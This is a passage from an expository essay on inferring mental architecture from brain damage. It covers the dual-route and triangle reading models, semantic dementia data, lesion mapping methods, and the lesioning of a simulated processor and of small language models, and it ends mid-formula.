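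A double dissociation supports a narrower conclusion than the traditional one. If two patients show a crossover too large to be chance, and their abilities were similar before their injuries, then the injuries differ in more than severity. The two tasks must also depend differently on whatever the injuries affected. This doesn't show that either task has a component of its own, or that any component matches the researcher's name for the task. It also doesn't show that the difference lies between two components, because Bullinaria's large network produced a crossover when he varied the kind of damage.

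SBY and VER therefore probably lost different things, but their scores for living and non-living things cannot identify what those were. Other mistakes are more helpful. Warrington and Shallice's patients, who had trouble with living things, also did badly with gemstones and fabrics. One patient with the opposite problem still knew about bridges and windmills. A store for living things would not explain these exceptions, but a loss of visual knowledge might, if people know gemstones and bridges mainly by how they look.

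## Two computer models of reading and the patients meant to decide between them

Mistakes are most useful to a theorist when each theory specifies in advance which ones it allows. Two groups of researchers have written their theories of reading aloud as computer models. Caramazza and Coltheart thought that such models would make it much easier to find experiments for which the theories predict different results. The two models make different predictions about whether someone who loses the meaning of an irregular word such as BLOOD will also have trouble reading it aloud. Coltheart and Henson had already disagreed on this question.

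### BLOOD in the dual-route model

Coltheart and four colleagues described the dual-route cascaded model, a program that implements the two-route theory, in *DRC* (2001). "Cascaded" means that each stage begins passing activity to the next before finishing its own work. The team reported that many word properties that speed up or slow down human readers had the same effect on the program.

The letters of BLOOD activate the word's entry in a store of spellings, which activates its entry in a store of sounds. Meanwhile, the rules convert B, L, OO and D into a pronunciation that rhymes with "food". Both routes feed the same set of speech-sound units and differ only in the vowel they activate. The undamaged model produces the stored pronunciation.

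If a researcher deletes the spelling entry for BLOOD, the model can use only its rules and pronounces the word to rhyme with "food". The full theory also has a path from spelling to sound through meaning, but the programmers left it out of the model because the direct path between the two stores can pronounce every known word. Losing a word's meaning should therefore not affect reading it aloud.

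### BLOOD in the triangle model

The rival is the triangle model, a connectionist network that *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) developed from an earlier one. Its three corners are groups of units for spelling, sound and meaning. A word such as BLOOD is represented by a pattern of activity in each group, not by a unit of its own. The network learns the connections between these patterns as it is trained on thousands of one-syllable words.

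The direct pathway from spelling to sound learns from every word that contains OO, including FOOD, GOOD and BLOOD. Plaut and his colleagues found that this pathway could learn both regular and irregular words without help from meaning, and could then read invented words too. They then trained it again with an extra signal to the speech-sound units, which stood in for meaning. This time the direct pathway specialised in common words and regular spellings, while irregular words, especially rare ones, came to depend more on the extra signal. Training adjusts connections only while there is an error to correct, so the direct pathway learned less about words that the extra signal was already helping to pronounce.

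After this training, the direct pathway gives some support to all three vowels that OO can have in such words, and the signal from meaning makes the right one the strongest. If damage weakens that signal enough, the model may pronounce BLOOD to rhyme with "food" or "good". As the signal weakens, errors appear first on rare irregular words.

In these simulations, "meaning" was only an extra input to the sound units, stronger for common words. Neither program contained any knowledge of what a word such as "blood" means, although the dispute was about the role of that knowledge.

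### Fifty-one people losing the meanings of words

Semantic dementia is a good test of the two models because it damages knowledge of meaning while leaving many other abilities fairly intact. If the triangle model is right, almost everyone with the disease should start to misread irregular words, and those who have lost more of that knowledge should misread more of them. The dual-route model doesn't predict any connection between the two problems. When patients have both, its defenders assume that the disease has also damaged a neighbouring part of the brain that the lexical route needs.

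In *SD-Squared*, Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2007) tested this with 100 sets of reading scores from 51 patients, collected between 1991 and 2006. Each patient read 168 words, split equally between common and rare, regular and irregular. The measure of meaning was the average of patients' scores for naming pictures and for matching spoken words to pictures, neither of which involved reading. The table gives the average percentage of words that patients read correctly, with 25 sets of scores in each row.

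| Loss of meaning | Common regular | Rare regular | Common irregular | Rare irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 99 | 94 | 96 | 75 |
| Mild to moderate | 96 | 89 | 93 | 64 |
| Moderate to severe | 93 | 81 | 83 | 51 |
| Severe | 88 | 73 | 64 | 34 |

The score for meaning accounted for half the variation in reading rare irregular words (a correlation of about 0.71). On the best-fitting line, a patient scoring 80% for meaning would read about 76% of these words correctly, and one scoring 20% would read about 39%. The analysis treated all 100 sets of scores as independent, although one patient contributed seven, so it overstated the precision of these figures. But the relationship was almost as strong among the 27 patients tested more than once, and it held as individual patients declined.

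General decline is a poor explanation, because the score for meaning accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in reading invented words, which should be at least as hard to read as rare regular words. This comparison used only 34 sets of scores.

The averages from a new simulation with the triangle model predicted over 90% of the variation in the patients' averages. Part of that success came from making the damaged signal from meaning noisy as well as weak, which Woollams and her colleagues did because the 1996 simulation had not produced the decline in reading rare regular words. The change was reasonable, since patients sometimes call a goat a dog, which suggests that damaged meaning can activate the wrong sounds. But earlier reports had already described patients who misread rare regular words, so the new simulation didn't predict this decline in advance.

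The correlation still favours the triangle model, because its absence would have been strong evidence against that model. The dual-route model was compatible with a strong correlation, a weak one or none.

### Patients who lost the meaning but could still read the word

A few single cases did not fit the correlation. The best known was WLP, who almost certainly had semantic dementia. She had clearly lost much of her knowledge of word meanings but read common irregular words normally. Nobody tested her systematically on rare irregular words, and some years later she was misreading common ones too.

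A better case is EM, a woman with semantic dementia described in a 2005 report. She had a marked loss of meaning, yet read irregular words perfectly. She was also very accurate at telling real words from invented ones that sounded the same, which a reader can't do by sound alone. Woollams and colleagues pointed out that some of the invented words, such as "forkk" and "trree", looked odd enough that she could have rejected them without knowing the real spellings. This weakens the evidence that EM had an intact store of spellings, but it doesn't explain how she read the irregular words.

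Other researchers had described the same combination after strokes and in Alzheimer's disease. The reverse is rarer, but one patient, NW, misread some irregular words after a brain injury and still scored perfectly on naming pictures and matching words to them.

The 51 patients included exceptions of both kinds. At their first test, MA, EB and MG read rare irregular words normally despite a clear loss of meaning. WM and JP read these words badly while their scores for meaning were still in the normal range. However, harder tests showed that both had already begun to lose meaning.

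On the traditional reasoning, EM's case alone would refute the claim that readers need meaning to pronounce irregular words. Her case and NW's would together form a double dissociation between knowing what words mean and knowing how they sound.

### What the readers were like before the illness

The triangle modellers replied that some people had depended less on meaning than others before they became ill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader's direct pathway gives 30 points of support to the correct vowel in BLOOD and 50 to the strongest wrong vowel. If intact meaning adds 60 points to the correct vowel, this reader gets the word right when more than a third of the signal from meaning survives. If another reader's direct pathway gives the correct vowel 45 points, just over a twelfth of the signal is enough. A reader whose direct pathway gives it 55 points doesn't need meaning at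 all.

A researcher who knows only a patient's scores after the illness began can choose a starting value that fits almost anyone. Playfoot, Billington and Tree (2018), in *Reading and visual word recognition ability in Semantic Dementia*, therefore argued that testing each patient only once could not refute this explanation. Woollams and colleagues admitted that it was hard to test without knowing how patients had read before they became ill. They accepted that a reader might never need meaning, but thought this very unlikely because sharing the work between pathways is more efficient.

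They included the idea in their simulation by training five versions of the network, each with a different amount of help from meaning. They weighted the middle version three times as heavily as each of the two extreme versions, partly because earlier researchers had reported so few exceptions. The simulation therefore can't explain why exceptions are rare, because the modellers had assumed that they were.

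The explanation did predict that, because the disease keeps getting worse, every patient who reads well at first should eventually fail. MA, EB and MG all did, as WLP had before them. But a dual-route theorist who thinks the disease spreads would expect the same decline. MG's result is especially weak evidence because she had moved away, and by the time the researchers saw her again she was near the bottom of the scale on everything. Nobody had published follow-up tests of EM when Woollams and her colleagues wrote.

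A more useful prediction concerns healthy people. Readers pronounce rare irregular words more easily when the meaning is easy to picture, which suggests that meaning helps. In 1999 Strain and Herdman found that the size of this effect differed between groups of healthy adults who differed in their skill at converting letters into sounds. Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2010), in *SD-Squared Revisited*, proposed using the effect to measure how much each person relies on meaning. Modellers can choose a value for this reliance after seeing a patient's scores, but with such a measure they would have to determine it beforehand. If people with a large effect were no more dependent on meaning in other tests, the explanation would be hard to defend.

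Modellers can also appeal to recovery after an injury. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph, in *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, damaged a copy of the 1996 network and then retrained it to see whether recovery could help explain the patterns found in patients. Recovery surely affects how patients read, but researchers would also have to measure it before a patient could count strongly against the model.

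### The same scores from the dual-route model

Coltheart, Tree and Saunders (2010), in *Computational modeling of reading in semantic dementia*, set out to show that the dual-route model could also account for the 51 patients. They made 40,200 damaged versions of the model by deleting different proportions of the words in its lexicon and of its letter-sound rules. For each of the 100 sets of scores, they picked the version that read most like the patient. The reading of these versions was related to the patients' scores for meaning in much the same way as the patients' own reading was.

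That relationship was almost guaranteed. If each version reads like a particular patient, its scores must be related to that patient's knowledge of meaning in roughly the same way as the patient's own scores are. So the match doesn't explain why the two abilities decline together.

The simulation did establish something narrower. For each patient, two amounts of damage had to reproduce four scores for words and sometimes a fifth for invented words. Not every set of scores is possible, because both routes can read a regular word. The theory gives an equation for this, in which *P* is the probability of reading an item correctly:

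*P*(regular) = *P*(irregular) + [1 − *P*(irregular)] × *P*(invented)

Someone who reads half of the irregular words and 80% of the invented ones should read 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 90% of the regular words. The patients' scores correlated with the equation's predictions at about 0.93 for common words and 0.92 for rare ones. When Woollams and colleagues applied the equation to scores from their damaged triangle network, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.91. Any model with two partly independent ways of reading a word will come close to the equation's predictions, so even this unusually precise test couldn't separate the two-route theory from the triangle model.

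Woollams and her colleagues also accused the dual-route modellers of fitting random variation in the scores. Semantic dementia doesn't get better, but the versions of the model chosen to match the patients sometimes had less damage at a later test than at an earlier one. Damage to the lexicon fell in about 10% of the intervals between tests, and damage to the rules in about 27%. For the patient VH, the best matches had lost 45% of the lexicon at one test, 34.5% at the next and 46% at the one after. This is good evidence that the procedure was fitting chance variation. It doesn't refute the dual-route model, because the modellers could have required damage to increase and accepted a looser match.

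The two groups couldn't agree on which simulation fitted better either. Coltheart and his colleagues claimed a closer fit, but Woollams and her colleagues objected that the comparison used patients' scores for meaning with one model and the model's own damage settings with the other. They recalculated with damage settings for both and concluded that the triangle model was closer on every measure. One of those measures was the intercept, the reading score that a fitted line predicts when the other variable is zero. Zero meant that no meaning was left for the patients and the triangle model, but it meant no damage for the dual-route model. The patients' intercept of 27% for rare irregular words and the dual-route model's 122% therefore describe opposite ends of the scale, and the gap between them is no reason to prefer the triangle model.

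Research on recognising words followed a similar course. Triangle theorists had found that when people with semantic dementia chose between a rare real word and an invented one that sounded the same, they tended to pick the one with the more typical spelling. The theorists took this as a sign that recognising words requires meaning. Coltheart, Saunders and Tree then reproduced the result by deleting words from the dual-route model's lexicon. *Computational modelling of the effects of semantic dementia* (2010) also argued that the triangle network used for the 51 patients could not reproduce it.

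### The trouble with MA

The patients read invented words somewhat worse than healthy people, and the 2007 triangle simulation did not address this. After Coltheart's group pointed out the omission, Woollams and colleagues added a small amount of noise whenever the network read an invented word. The network then averaged 81% correct, close to the patients' 79%. They reasoned that an invented word partly activates the meanings of words that look like it, and that damaged meanings interfere with its pronunciation. This is plausible, but they gave no independent reason for the amount of noise they chose.

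Coltheart's group expected the reading of invented words to get worse late in the disease, as damage reached the rules. The full set of scores didn't support this. They then left out five results from MA, whose difficulty with invented words had appeared unusually early, and found a weak relationship between the reading of invented words and the loss of meaning. Woollams and her colleagues objected that researchers should explain an exception rather than remove it.

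MA was also one of the three patients who at first read rare irregular words normally despite losing meaning. The triangle modellers had explained this by saying that she relied unusually heavily on the direct pathway. But that pathway also reads invented words, and in their simulation the networks that relied least on meaning had the least trouble with invented words after damage, so MA should have been good at them. The dual-route model can explain her pattern as early damage to the rules and to meaning while the lexicon was intact, although Coltheart and his colleagues could not say why the rules had failed so early.

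This evidence for the dual-route model is modest because MA's first score for irregular words was within the normal scatter around the group's trend. But the evidence comes from her pattern across three abilities, which an average over 51 patients would hide.

### Looking for the damage in the brain

The dual-route explanation of the correlation depends on the disease spreading to an area that the lexical route needs. Coltheart and colleagues suggested the visual word form area, and thought damage there might cause patients to misread irregular words. They added that the model does not specify where its components are in the brain.

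Woollams and colleagues tested the suggestion on two of the 51 patients, EK and BS, whose scans were available. BS read 91% of rare regular words but only 50% of rare irregular ones, and EK read 48% and 33%. Neither had lost tissue in that area at the time. Another study, which included several of the same patients, had measured brain metabolism and found no reliable abnormality in the area. These results count against the suggested location, but not against a lexicon somewhere else. Coltheart and his colleagues had declined to commit the model to any location, which protected it from results like these.

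Playfoot and colleagues followed two more people with semantic dementia, JD and NJ, testing them every six to twelve months and scanning each twice. At the start, NJ scored lower than JD at matching related pictures (73% versus 91%) but read more of the rare irregular words (88% versus 74%). If JD had relied more on meaning before the illness, a further loss of meaning should have harmed JD's reading more than NJ's. But the researchers found little connection in either patient between the loss of meaning and the decline in reading irregular words. The scans suggested that the decline in reading might depend on brain shrinkage both inside and outside the region usually associated with meaning.

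Tree had worked on the dual-route simulation. Two patients with a few test sessions each are also a small sample for detecting a relationship, and the measures of meaning differed from those in the 2007 study. One was a test of grammar, and the other offered only two choices, so guessing would score about 50%. The study shows that the relationship may not hold in every patient, but it can't outweigh the results from 51 patients.

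Playfoot and his colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which Binder and others tested 45 stroke survivors. The participants' scores on a test of meaning were unrelated to how often they pronounced irregular words by rule. These mispronunciations were associated with damage to a region towards the back of the left temporal lobe, separate from the regions linked to errors on the test of meaning. Binder's group suggested that the same reading problem might have two causes, only one of which involves a loss of meaning.

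This result counts against the view that misreading irregular words always comes from a loss of meaning. Triangle theorists could still say that the strokes cut the connections from meaning to sound but left meaning intact. They would need to show that the damaged region carries those connections. Otherwise, their explanation would be as hard to test as one that relies on a lexicon with no known location in the brain.

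### Whether the errors ran out of power

Patients' errors did constrain both theories. After the 2007 study, dual-route theorists had to explain why loss of meaning and misreading occur together so often in semantic dementia. After EM and the stroke patients, triangle theorists could no longer claim that the two always occur together. In response, the triangle modellers appealed to how a patient had read before the illness, and the dual-route modellers to how far the disease had spread, but neither side had measured the factor it appealed to. Both theories could then fit almost any combination of scores for meaning and reading.

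The triangle modellers' response led to the better new prediction, which was about differences between healthy readers. The 2010 dual-route simulation didn't lead to a new prediction, but the idea of spreading damage did after someone specified a location in the brain.

Both groups also relied mainly on the percentage of words that patients read correctly, and made less use of their mistakes. The rule for OO explains why a patient might read BLOOD to rhyme with "food", but not why one might rhyme it with "good", whereas the triangle model allows both errors. Woollams and colleagues counted these errors together, so their totals don't show how often patients made the kind that a strict rule can't explain. They did find that as patients lost meaning, they made more errors such as reading FOOD to rhyme with "good". The increase was only two or three percentage points over the whole range, but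 letter-sound rules alone would not produce it.

Another test is whether the words a patient misreads are the ones whose meanings the patient has lost. If damage happens to affect two neighbouring systems, there is no obvious reason for the words to match. Hillis and Caramazza had reported such a match in the 1990s. Rare words are vulnerable in both systems, so a convincing test would have to compare equally common words. If the match remained, the dual-route theory could not explain it by assuming different overall amounts of damage.

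## What became of research on patients with brain damage

Fewer researchers now do the word-by-word testing, on several tasks, needed to find out whether each patient misreads the words whose meanings they have lost. Mahon and Costa recall that studies of people with brain injuries were the dominant approach in human cognitive neuroscience in 1984, when Caramazza and Coltheart founded the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology*. By 2017 fewer researchers relied on these studies, and the journal had widened its scope. It now also publishes brain data from healthy people and studies that begin from a theory of cognition but contribute mainly to clinical practice.

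### How far the single case declined

Mazzi and Savazzi (2019), in *The Glamor of Old-Style Single-Case Studies in the Neuroimaging Era*, report that high-impact journals publish far fewer single-case studies than they used to, and that these studies receive about a third as many citations as imaging papers. Several journals that once published single-case studies now accept only a selected few.

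The citation figure comes partly from a 2005 study by Fellows and colleagues, so the gap isn't new. It is also hard to interpret, because researchers tend to cite work that uses their own methods, and a method with few users will get few citations however good it is. The journals' policies are stronger evidence, because a researcher who can't publish single cases has little reason to study them. *Cortex* instead opened a section for single cases, but its editors did so to counteract the decline.

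Caramazza accepts that enthusiasm has waned somewhat, and adds that theorists now make less use of the findings they already have. This neglect is harder to excuse than a shortage of new cases, because LB's spelling errors are as informative now as they were in 1990.

### Why researchers moved on

Caramazza suggests that people misjudged what each way of studying the mind could achieve. Cognitive neuropsychologists can't choose their patients' injuries, so they should expect slower progress than researchers who can run controlled experiments. This is fair, but people could use the same argument to excuse slow progress in any field unless someone first says how much progress to expect.

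Patients with selective deficits were hard to find, and the team that Price joined in London screened large numbers of stroke patients to identify them. Researchers with a scanner can recruit healthy volunteers instead, and Mazzi and Savazzi think scanning moved the field towards studying healthy people and groups of patients. Page's story of a researcher who won funding only after adding scans suggests that funders encouraged the same shift.

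These pressures would have reduced the number of single-case studies even if nobody had found fault with the reasoning. Patterson and Plaut's objections don't depend on a shortage of informative patients. The pressures and the objections coincided, so we can't tell from the decline alone which mattered more. Chatterjee, whom Mazzi and Savazzi quote, complained in 2005 that researchers were mistaking an advance in methods for "a paradigmatic shift in understanding".

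Mazzi and Savazzi's own patient, SL, shows how a single case can still challenge a theory. One influential theory holds that people become aware of what they see only when the primary visual cortex receives signals back from other areas. A stroke had destroyed all of SL's primary visual cortex on the left, which left her blind on the right. Yet in a considerable number of trials she reported some experience of things researchers showed her on that side, contrary to the theory. Two other well-known patients, FS and GY, also had no activity in the damaged visual cortex, but they almost never reported such experiences. A reader who knew only one of these patients could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. The theory is also about what a brain area contributes to awareness, so SL's case does not bear on functional architecture in Coltheart's sense.

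### Case series and the patients who do not fit

Myrna Schwartz and Gary Dell argued in 2010 that case series should complement single-case studies. They thought the differences between patients were the most useful part of the data, because researchers could see which abilities vary together and try to explain why. A group study, by contrast, treats those differences as noise around an average.

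Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), who had published case series for more than 25 years, replied in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*. They define a case series more broadly, as a set of single-case studies in which every patient does the same tasks. Such a series can test predictions that a single-case study cannot. For example, one model of speech implied that patients who made a larger share of errors of meaning should also produce more real words among their sound errors, such as "card" for CART. Nickels and Howard looked for this correlation in 1995 and did not find it. They were still using types of error to infer the structure of the mind, but they drew on many patients instead of one.

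The two sides disagree more about exceptions. One theory holds that people have trouble reading invented words because of a general difficulty with speech sounds. A patient known as JH was already an exception, having the reading problem without any obvious difficulty with sounds. Howard and Nickels described the reverse in another patient, HB. He did as badly as many people with the reading problem on tasks such as separating the first sound from the rest of a spoken invented word, but he read invented words with normal speed and accuracy.

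In a case series, Crisp and Lambon Ralph found that the two abilities were correlated and concluded that the difficulty with sounds caused the reading problem. But they had recruited only people with reading disorders, which excluded HB. Nickels and colleagues argue that testing whether one impairment causes another requires recruiting people with the suspected cause, whether or not they show the effect. Causation may even run the other way. Healthy people use their knowledge of spelling to help them take spoken words apart, so losing that knowledge could make the sound tasks harder.

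Schwartz and Dell proposed giving extra tests to patients who don't fit the trend. Nickels and colleagues want every patient in the series to take the same tests. If a patient who doesn't fit turns out to have poor attention, the finding explains little until someone has checked the attention of the patients who do fit.

This is sound advice, but it adds testing to studies that already collect less from each patient than single-case studies do, and the lost detail can matter. For example, a patient called MK might name a picture of a bear as "beer", which is how BEAR would sound by the usual spelling rules. He seemed to have recalled the written word and then converted its letters into sounds. A researcher who recorded only whether each name was right would have missed this.

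Case series can also connect theory with treatment. Wendy Best and colleagues gave people with aphasia written or spoken cues to words they couldn't find. Written cues worked better for people who were more accurate at reading invented words, especially their first letter or sound. The severity of the naming problem made no difference. Presumably a written cue helps because the patient can turn it into the beginning of the spoken word.

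### Mapping symptoms onto damage

Larger samples also let researchers return to asking where in the brain each function lies, a question the diagram-makers had failed to answer. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, early researchers relied on individual patients, while modern lesion studies often include hundreds. So single-case studies declined, while other research on patients grew.

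In lesion-symptom mapping, researchers divide brain scans into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compare patients who have damage there with patients who don't. For example, if the patients with damage are reliably worse at naming pictures, researchers add that voxel to the map for naming.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, argued that this procedure puts functions in the wrong places. Strokes follow the blood supply, so damage to one voxel tends to come with damage to particular others. Suppose, for example, that people need both region A and region B to name pictures, and that region M lies between them but plays no part in naming.

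| Damaged regions | Patients | Can they name pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| A and M | 20 | no |
| B and M | 20 | no |
| M only | 5 | yes |
| none | 55 | yes |

Of the 45 patients with damage to M, 40 (89%) cannot name pictures, while all 55 without damage to M can. Damage to A looks less important, because 20 of the 80 patients without it (25%) cannot name pictures either. A researcher who tests one region at a time will conclude that M matters most, although M plays no part in naming pictures. Adding patients in the same proportions would make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

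*The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* argues more generally that the error is a bias caused by the way damage spreads, so repeating the study reinforces it. The bias can arise even if a function depends on a single voxel.

Mah and colleagues recommend multivariate methods, which consider all the voxels together. In the example, the five patients with damage to M alone can still name pictures, which suggests that naming does not depend on M. Without such patients, no statistical method could separate M from the combination of A and B. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, insists that everyone who uses strokes to locate functions needs these methods, even researchers with no interest in networks, because the main problem is the shape of the injuries.

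Researchers can measure the error by taking real injuries and deciding for themselves which regions will matter. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* did this with strokes. Methods that test one region at a time identified several areas even when only one mattered. When two mattered, these methods put them in the wrong places, while the multivariate methods did not. However, multivariate methods can give a more accurate map overall and still find less of the target region. *Methodological choices strongly modulate the sensitivity and specificity of lesion-symptom mapping analyses*, which ran simulations with scans from 959 stroke survivors, warns that results can vary substantially with the analysis settings.

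Maps can also leave out regions that matter. In the example, damage to B made A look less important, and the effect would be stronger if naming depended on ten regions. Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues examine this problem in *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* (2018). As recently as October 2026, *Critical Network Lesion-Symptom Mapping*, by Walker, Kurteff and colleagues, proposed an alternative to testing voxels separately, partly because differences in the overall size of injuries can distort the results.

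Some of these studies do use types of error. In 2009 Schwartz and colleagues linked errors of meaning in picture naming to damage in the left anterior temporal lobe, after allowing for how well each patient understood words. They concluded that damage there disrupts a stage between grasping the meaning and finding the sounds. Existing theories of naming already included this stage, and the study added its location. Nickels and colleagues point out that exceptions matter here too. One patient who makes such errors without damage to the area would show that the damage isn't necessary for them.

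Another response is to study diseases that don't follow the blood supply. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, recommends case series of people with diseases such as semantic dementia, which tend to spread through connected networks. Strokes usually spare the tip of the left temporal lobe, so researchers recognised its role in language only recently, by studying people with semantic dementia. Silveri also thinks that when abilities decline together in such a disease, it is unlikely to be merely because they depend on neighbouring tissue. That may be too hopeful, because a disease that regularly damages the same regions can make unrelated abilities decline together.

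### The dispute over lesion network mapping

People with the same symptom often have injuries in quite different parts of the brain. Amnesia, for example, can follow damage outside the hippocampus. Lesion network mapping, which dates from 2015, is based on the idea that such injuries may all disrupt one network. Researchers locate each patient's injury, then use scans of healthy people at rest to find the other regions where activity usually rises and falls with activity at that site. They then combine the results across patients. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* explains part of the method's appeal. Nobody can measure the connections of tissue that a stroke has destroyed, but this method estimates them from healthy brains and needs only the patient scans that hospitals already take.

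van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that the published networks for conditions as different as addiction, migraine and schizophrenia looked much the same. They traced this to the arithmetic. If each injury covers one region, the basic method reduces to:

*N*ᵣ = Σᵢ *C*ᵢᵣ

Here *C*ᵢᵣ is the strength of the connection between regions *i* and *r* in healthy people, the sum runs over the patients' damaged regions *i*, and *N*ᵣ is the value of the finished map at region *r*. The locations of the patients' damage determine only which rows of the healthy connection table go into the sum.

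Suppose a brain has four regions, A, B, C and D, with invented connection strengths. D has a connection of 0.6 with each of the others, which have connections of only 0.1 with one another. If one condition results from injuries to A and B, its map gives D a value of 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6) and C a value of 0.2 (0.1 + 0.1). If another condition results from injuries to B and C, its map gives D 1.2 and A 0.2. Both maps highlight D because it is well connected to every other region. With many scattered injuries, the map comes close to showing how well connected each region is in healthy people.

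van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published networks and found a significant trace of this chart in 78 of them. When they moved the injuries from several studies to random places, the new maps correlated with the originals at between 0.73 and 0.95. They could compare 78 maps directly with maps from random injuries, and 70 of these failed even a lenient test of whether they differed.

The method's users replied that they already correct for the overlap. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, one of the method's developers, re-analysed their own data and concluded that the maps were specific to each condition. They said the critics had left out the step that compares a condition's injuries with those from other conditions. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every network from one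 table of connections. Removing the common pattern is still reasonable to try, but its value depends on how much of each map remains afterwards.

In the preprint *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly moved the injuries around the brain 10,000 times, preserving their size, shape and overlap, and kept only the regions where the real map exceeded the random ones. Regions remained for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, but not for migraine, a mixture of injuries from different conditions, or artificial injuries. This only partly contradicts the critics, since eight of the 78 maps had also passed their test. The migraine result is weak evidence because the data included only 11 injuries. The visual result may reveal little about networks, since injuries that impair vision probably tend to lie in or near the visual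 system.

Predicting the deficits of new patients would be a stricter test of the method. Salvalaggio, De Filippo De Grazia and colleagues (2021) defended, in *Reply*, a study that compared ways of predicting problems with language, vision, movement, attention and memory in a large group of people who had recently had strokes. According to Askham, lesion network mapping did not predict these problems successfully. Cohen, Ferguson and Fox (2021) had disputed this in *Lesion network mapping predicts post-stroke behavioural deficits and improves localization*. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that Aaron Boes, another of the developers, also recommends testing predictions on independent samples and says his laboratory often finds that the method improves predictions.

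The outcome matters a great deal to medicine, because at least seven clinical trials rely on such maps. It matters much less to error-based inference, because even a correct network for migraine or addiction shows only where the disorder might arise, not what processes a person uses to read a word or recognise a face.

Cui and colleagues came closer to a question about cognition by comparing people unaware of their own paralysis with people unaware of their own blindness. They separated a network shared by both conditions from networks specific to each, which might suggest a common component in awareness of one's own body. But they had expected such a component and designed the analysis to extract whatever the two conditions' maps shared, so other evidence is needed to establish that the mind has one.

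### Price's case for large cohorts

Price wants to use large groups of patients to improve theories of cognition as well as maps of the brain. She thinks one kind of evidence is not enough. For example, two of her patients had damage to the left angular gyrus, but only one had trouble reading. Something other than the site of the damage must explain the difference. The two may have had different experience of reading, or used different parts of the brain to read.

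She proposes grouping patients by the site of their injuries, scanning them during a task to see which pathways they use, and comparing them with healthy people. A patient who has lost their usual pathway would have to switch to another, and might need practice or treatment to do so. Researchers would also look in behaviour or scans for signs of which pathway a person prefers. If a sign was reliable and the injury had not changed it, the triangle modellers could use it to measure how patients had read before they became ill, which they had lacked a way to do.

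Large cohorts might also help with abilities that fail together. Coltheart gave Price boxes of papers covering a hundred years of research on "pure alexia", a reading disorder that supposedly leaves other abilities intact. She repeatedly read that the patients also had trouble naming objects or colours. She couldn't tell from test scores alone whether reading and naming shared a process or merely depended on neighbouring parts of the brain. Scans of healthy people can show whether the two tasks activate the same area, and scans of the patients can show whether the injury damaged that area or cut its connections.

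This research is still an attempt to find the components of the mind, with patients' mistakes as one source of evidence among several. It also shares the problems of the other sources, including the difficulty of knowing what an active brain region is doing. Price's 2018 paper is more convincing about what such cohorts could reveal than about what they have revealed so far.

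## Damaging language models to learn how they work

Nobody knows the true design of the mind, so nobody can check a theory drawn from patients against it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscientists' methods, including lesions, on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I home computer. The simulation is accurate enough to run games for the Atari console, which used an almost identical chip.

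Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 processor and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining transistors, fewer than 400 of the chip's 3,510, were each needed for only one or two of the games. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a double dissociation between the two games.

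The chip has no part for Donkey Kong, though a researcher who didn't know the design might infer one from the lesions. Its transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders for binary digits, and one game may need a circuit that another can start without. The chip works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, operating on stored numbers and saving the result, and the lesions revealed almost nothing about this process. The parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and finds that those with no picture share damage to the video card. She learns that the card is necessary for a picture, but not how it produces one.

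The experiment was a harsh test of the method. Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game started, so they would have missed a wrong colour or a miscounted score. Psychologists learned from patients such as GR and LB by looking at the kind of mistake they made. Starting a game also involves many of the processor's functions at once, whereas psychologists try to use narrow tasks, such as reading SHUP aloud. Jonas and Kording accept that they could have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but they doubt that anyone can find a task that uses only one function of the brain.

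### Zeroing parts of a language model

Engineers designed the 6502 down to the last transistor, but nobody designed a language model's inner workings in such detail. Training sets the model's connection weights, and researchers then have to find out what the weights do. They can read and change every weight.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. Both add their results to a running total that later layers use.

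In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged seven kinds of weight matrix, the tables that hold a model's weights. Four belong to attention: the query and key matrices determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. The other three, the gate, up and down matrices, make up the feed-forward network. The researchers damaged one matrix in one layer at a time, setting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero.

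They damaged five models this way, each with about one billion parameters (mostly weights), from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each damaged model answered 20 prompts from an aphasia test adapted for text. For example, it had to repeat "catastrophe" and say whether people cut grass with an axe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another AI model, then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms. One model with a damaged gate matrix called the object used for cutting a "kneec". Another, with a damaged key matrix, wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

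Feed-forward damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs and attention damage in 56.8%, so neither was much more harmful overall. Roll and colleagues measured the difference in the pattern of symptoms as a distance:

δ = √Σₖ(*f*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²

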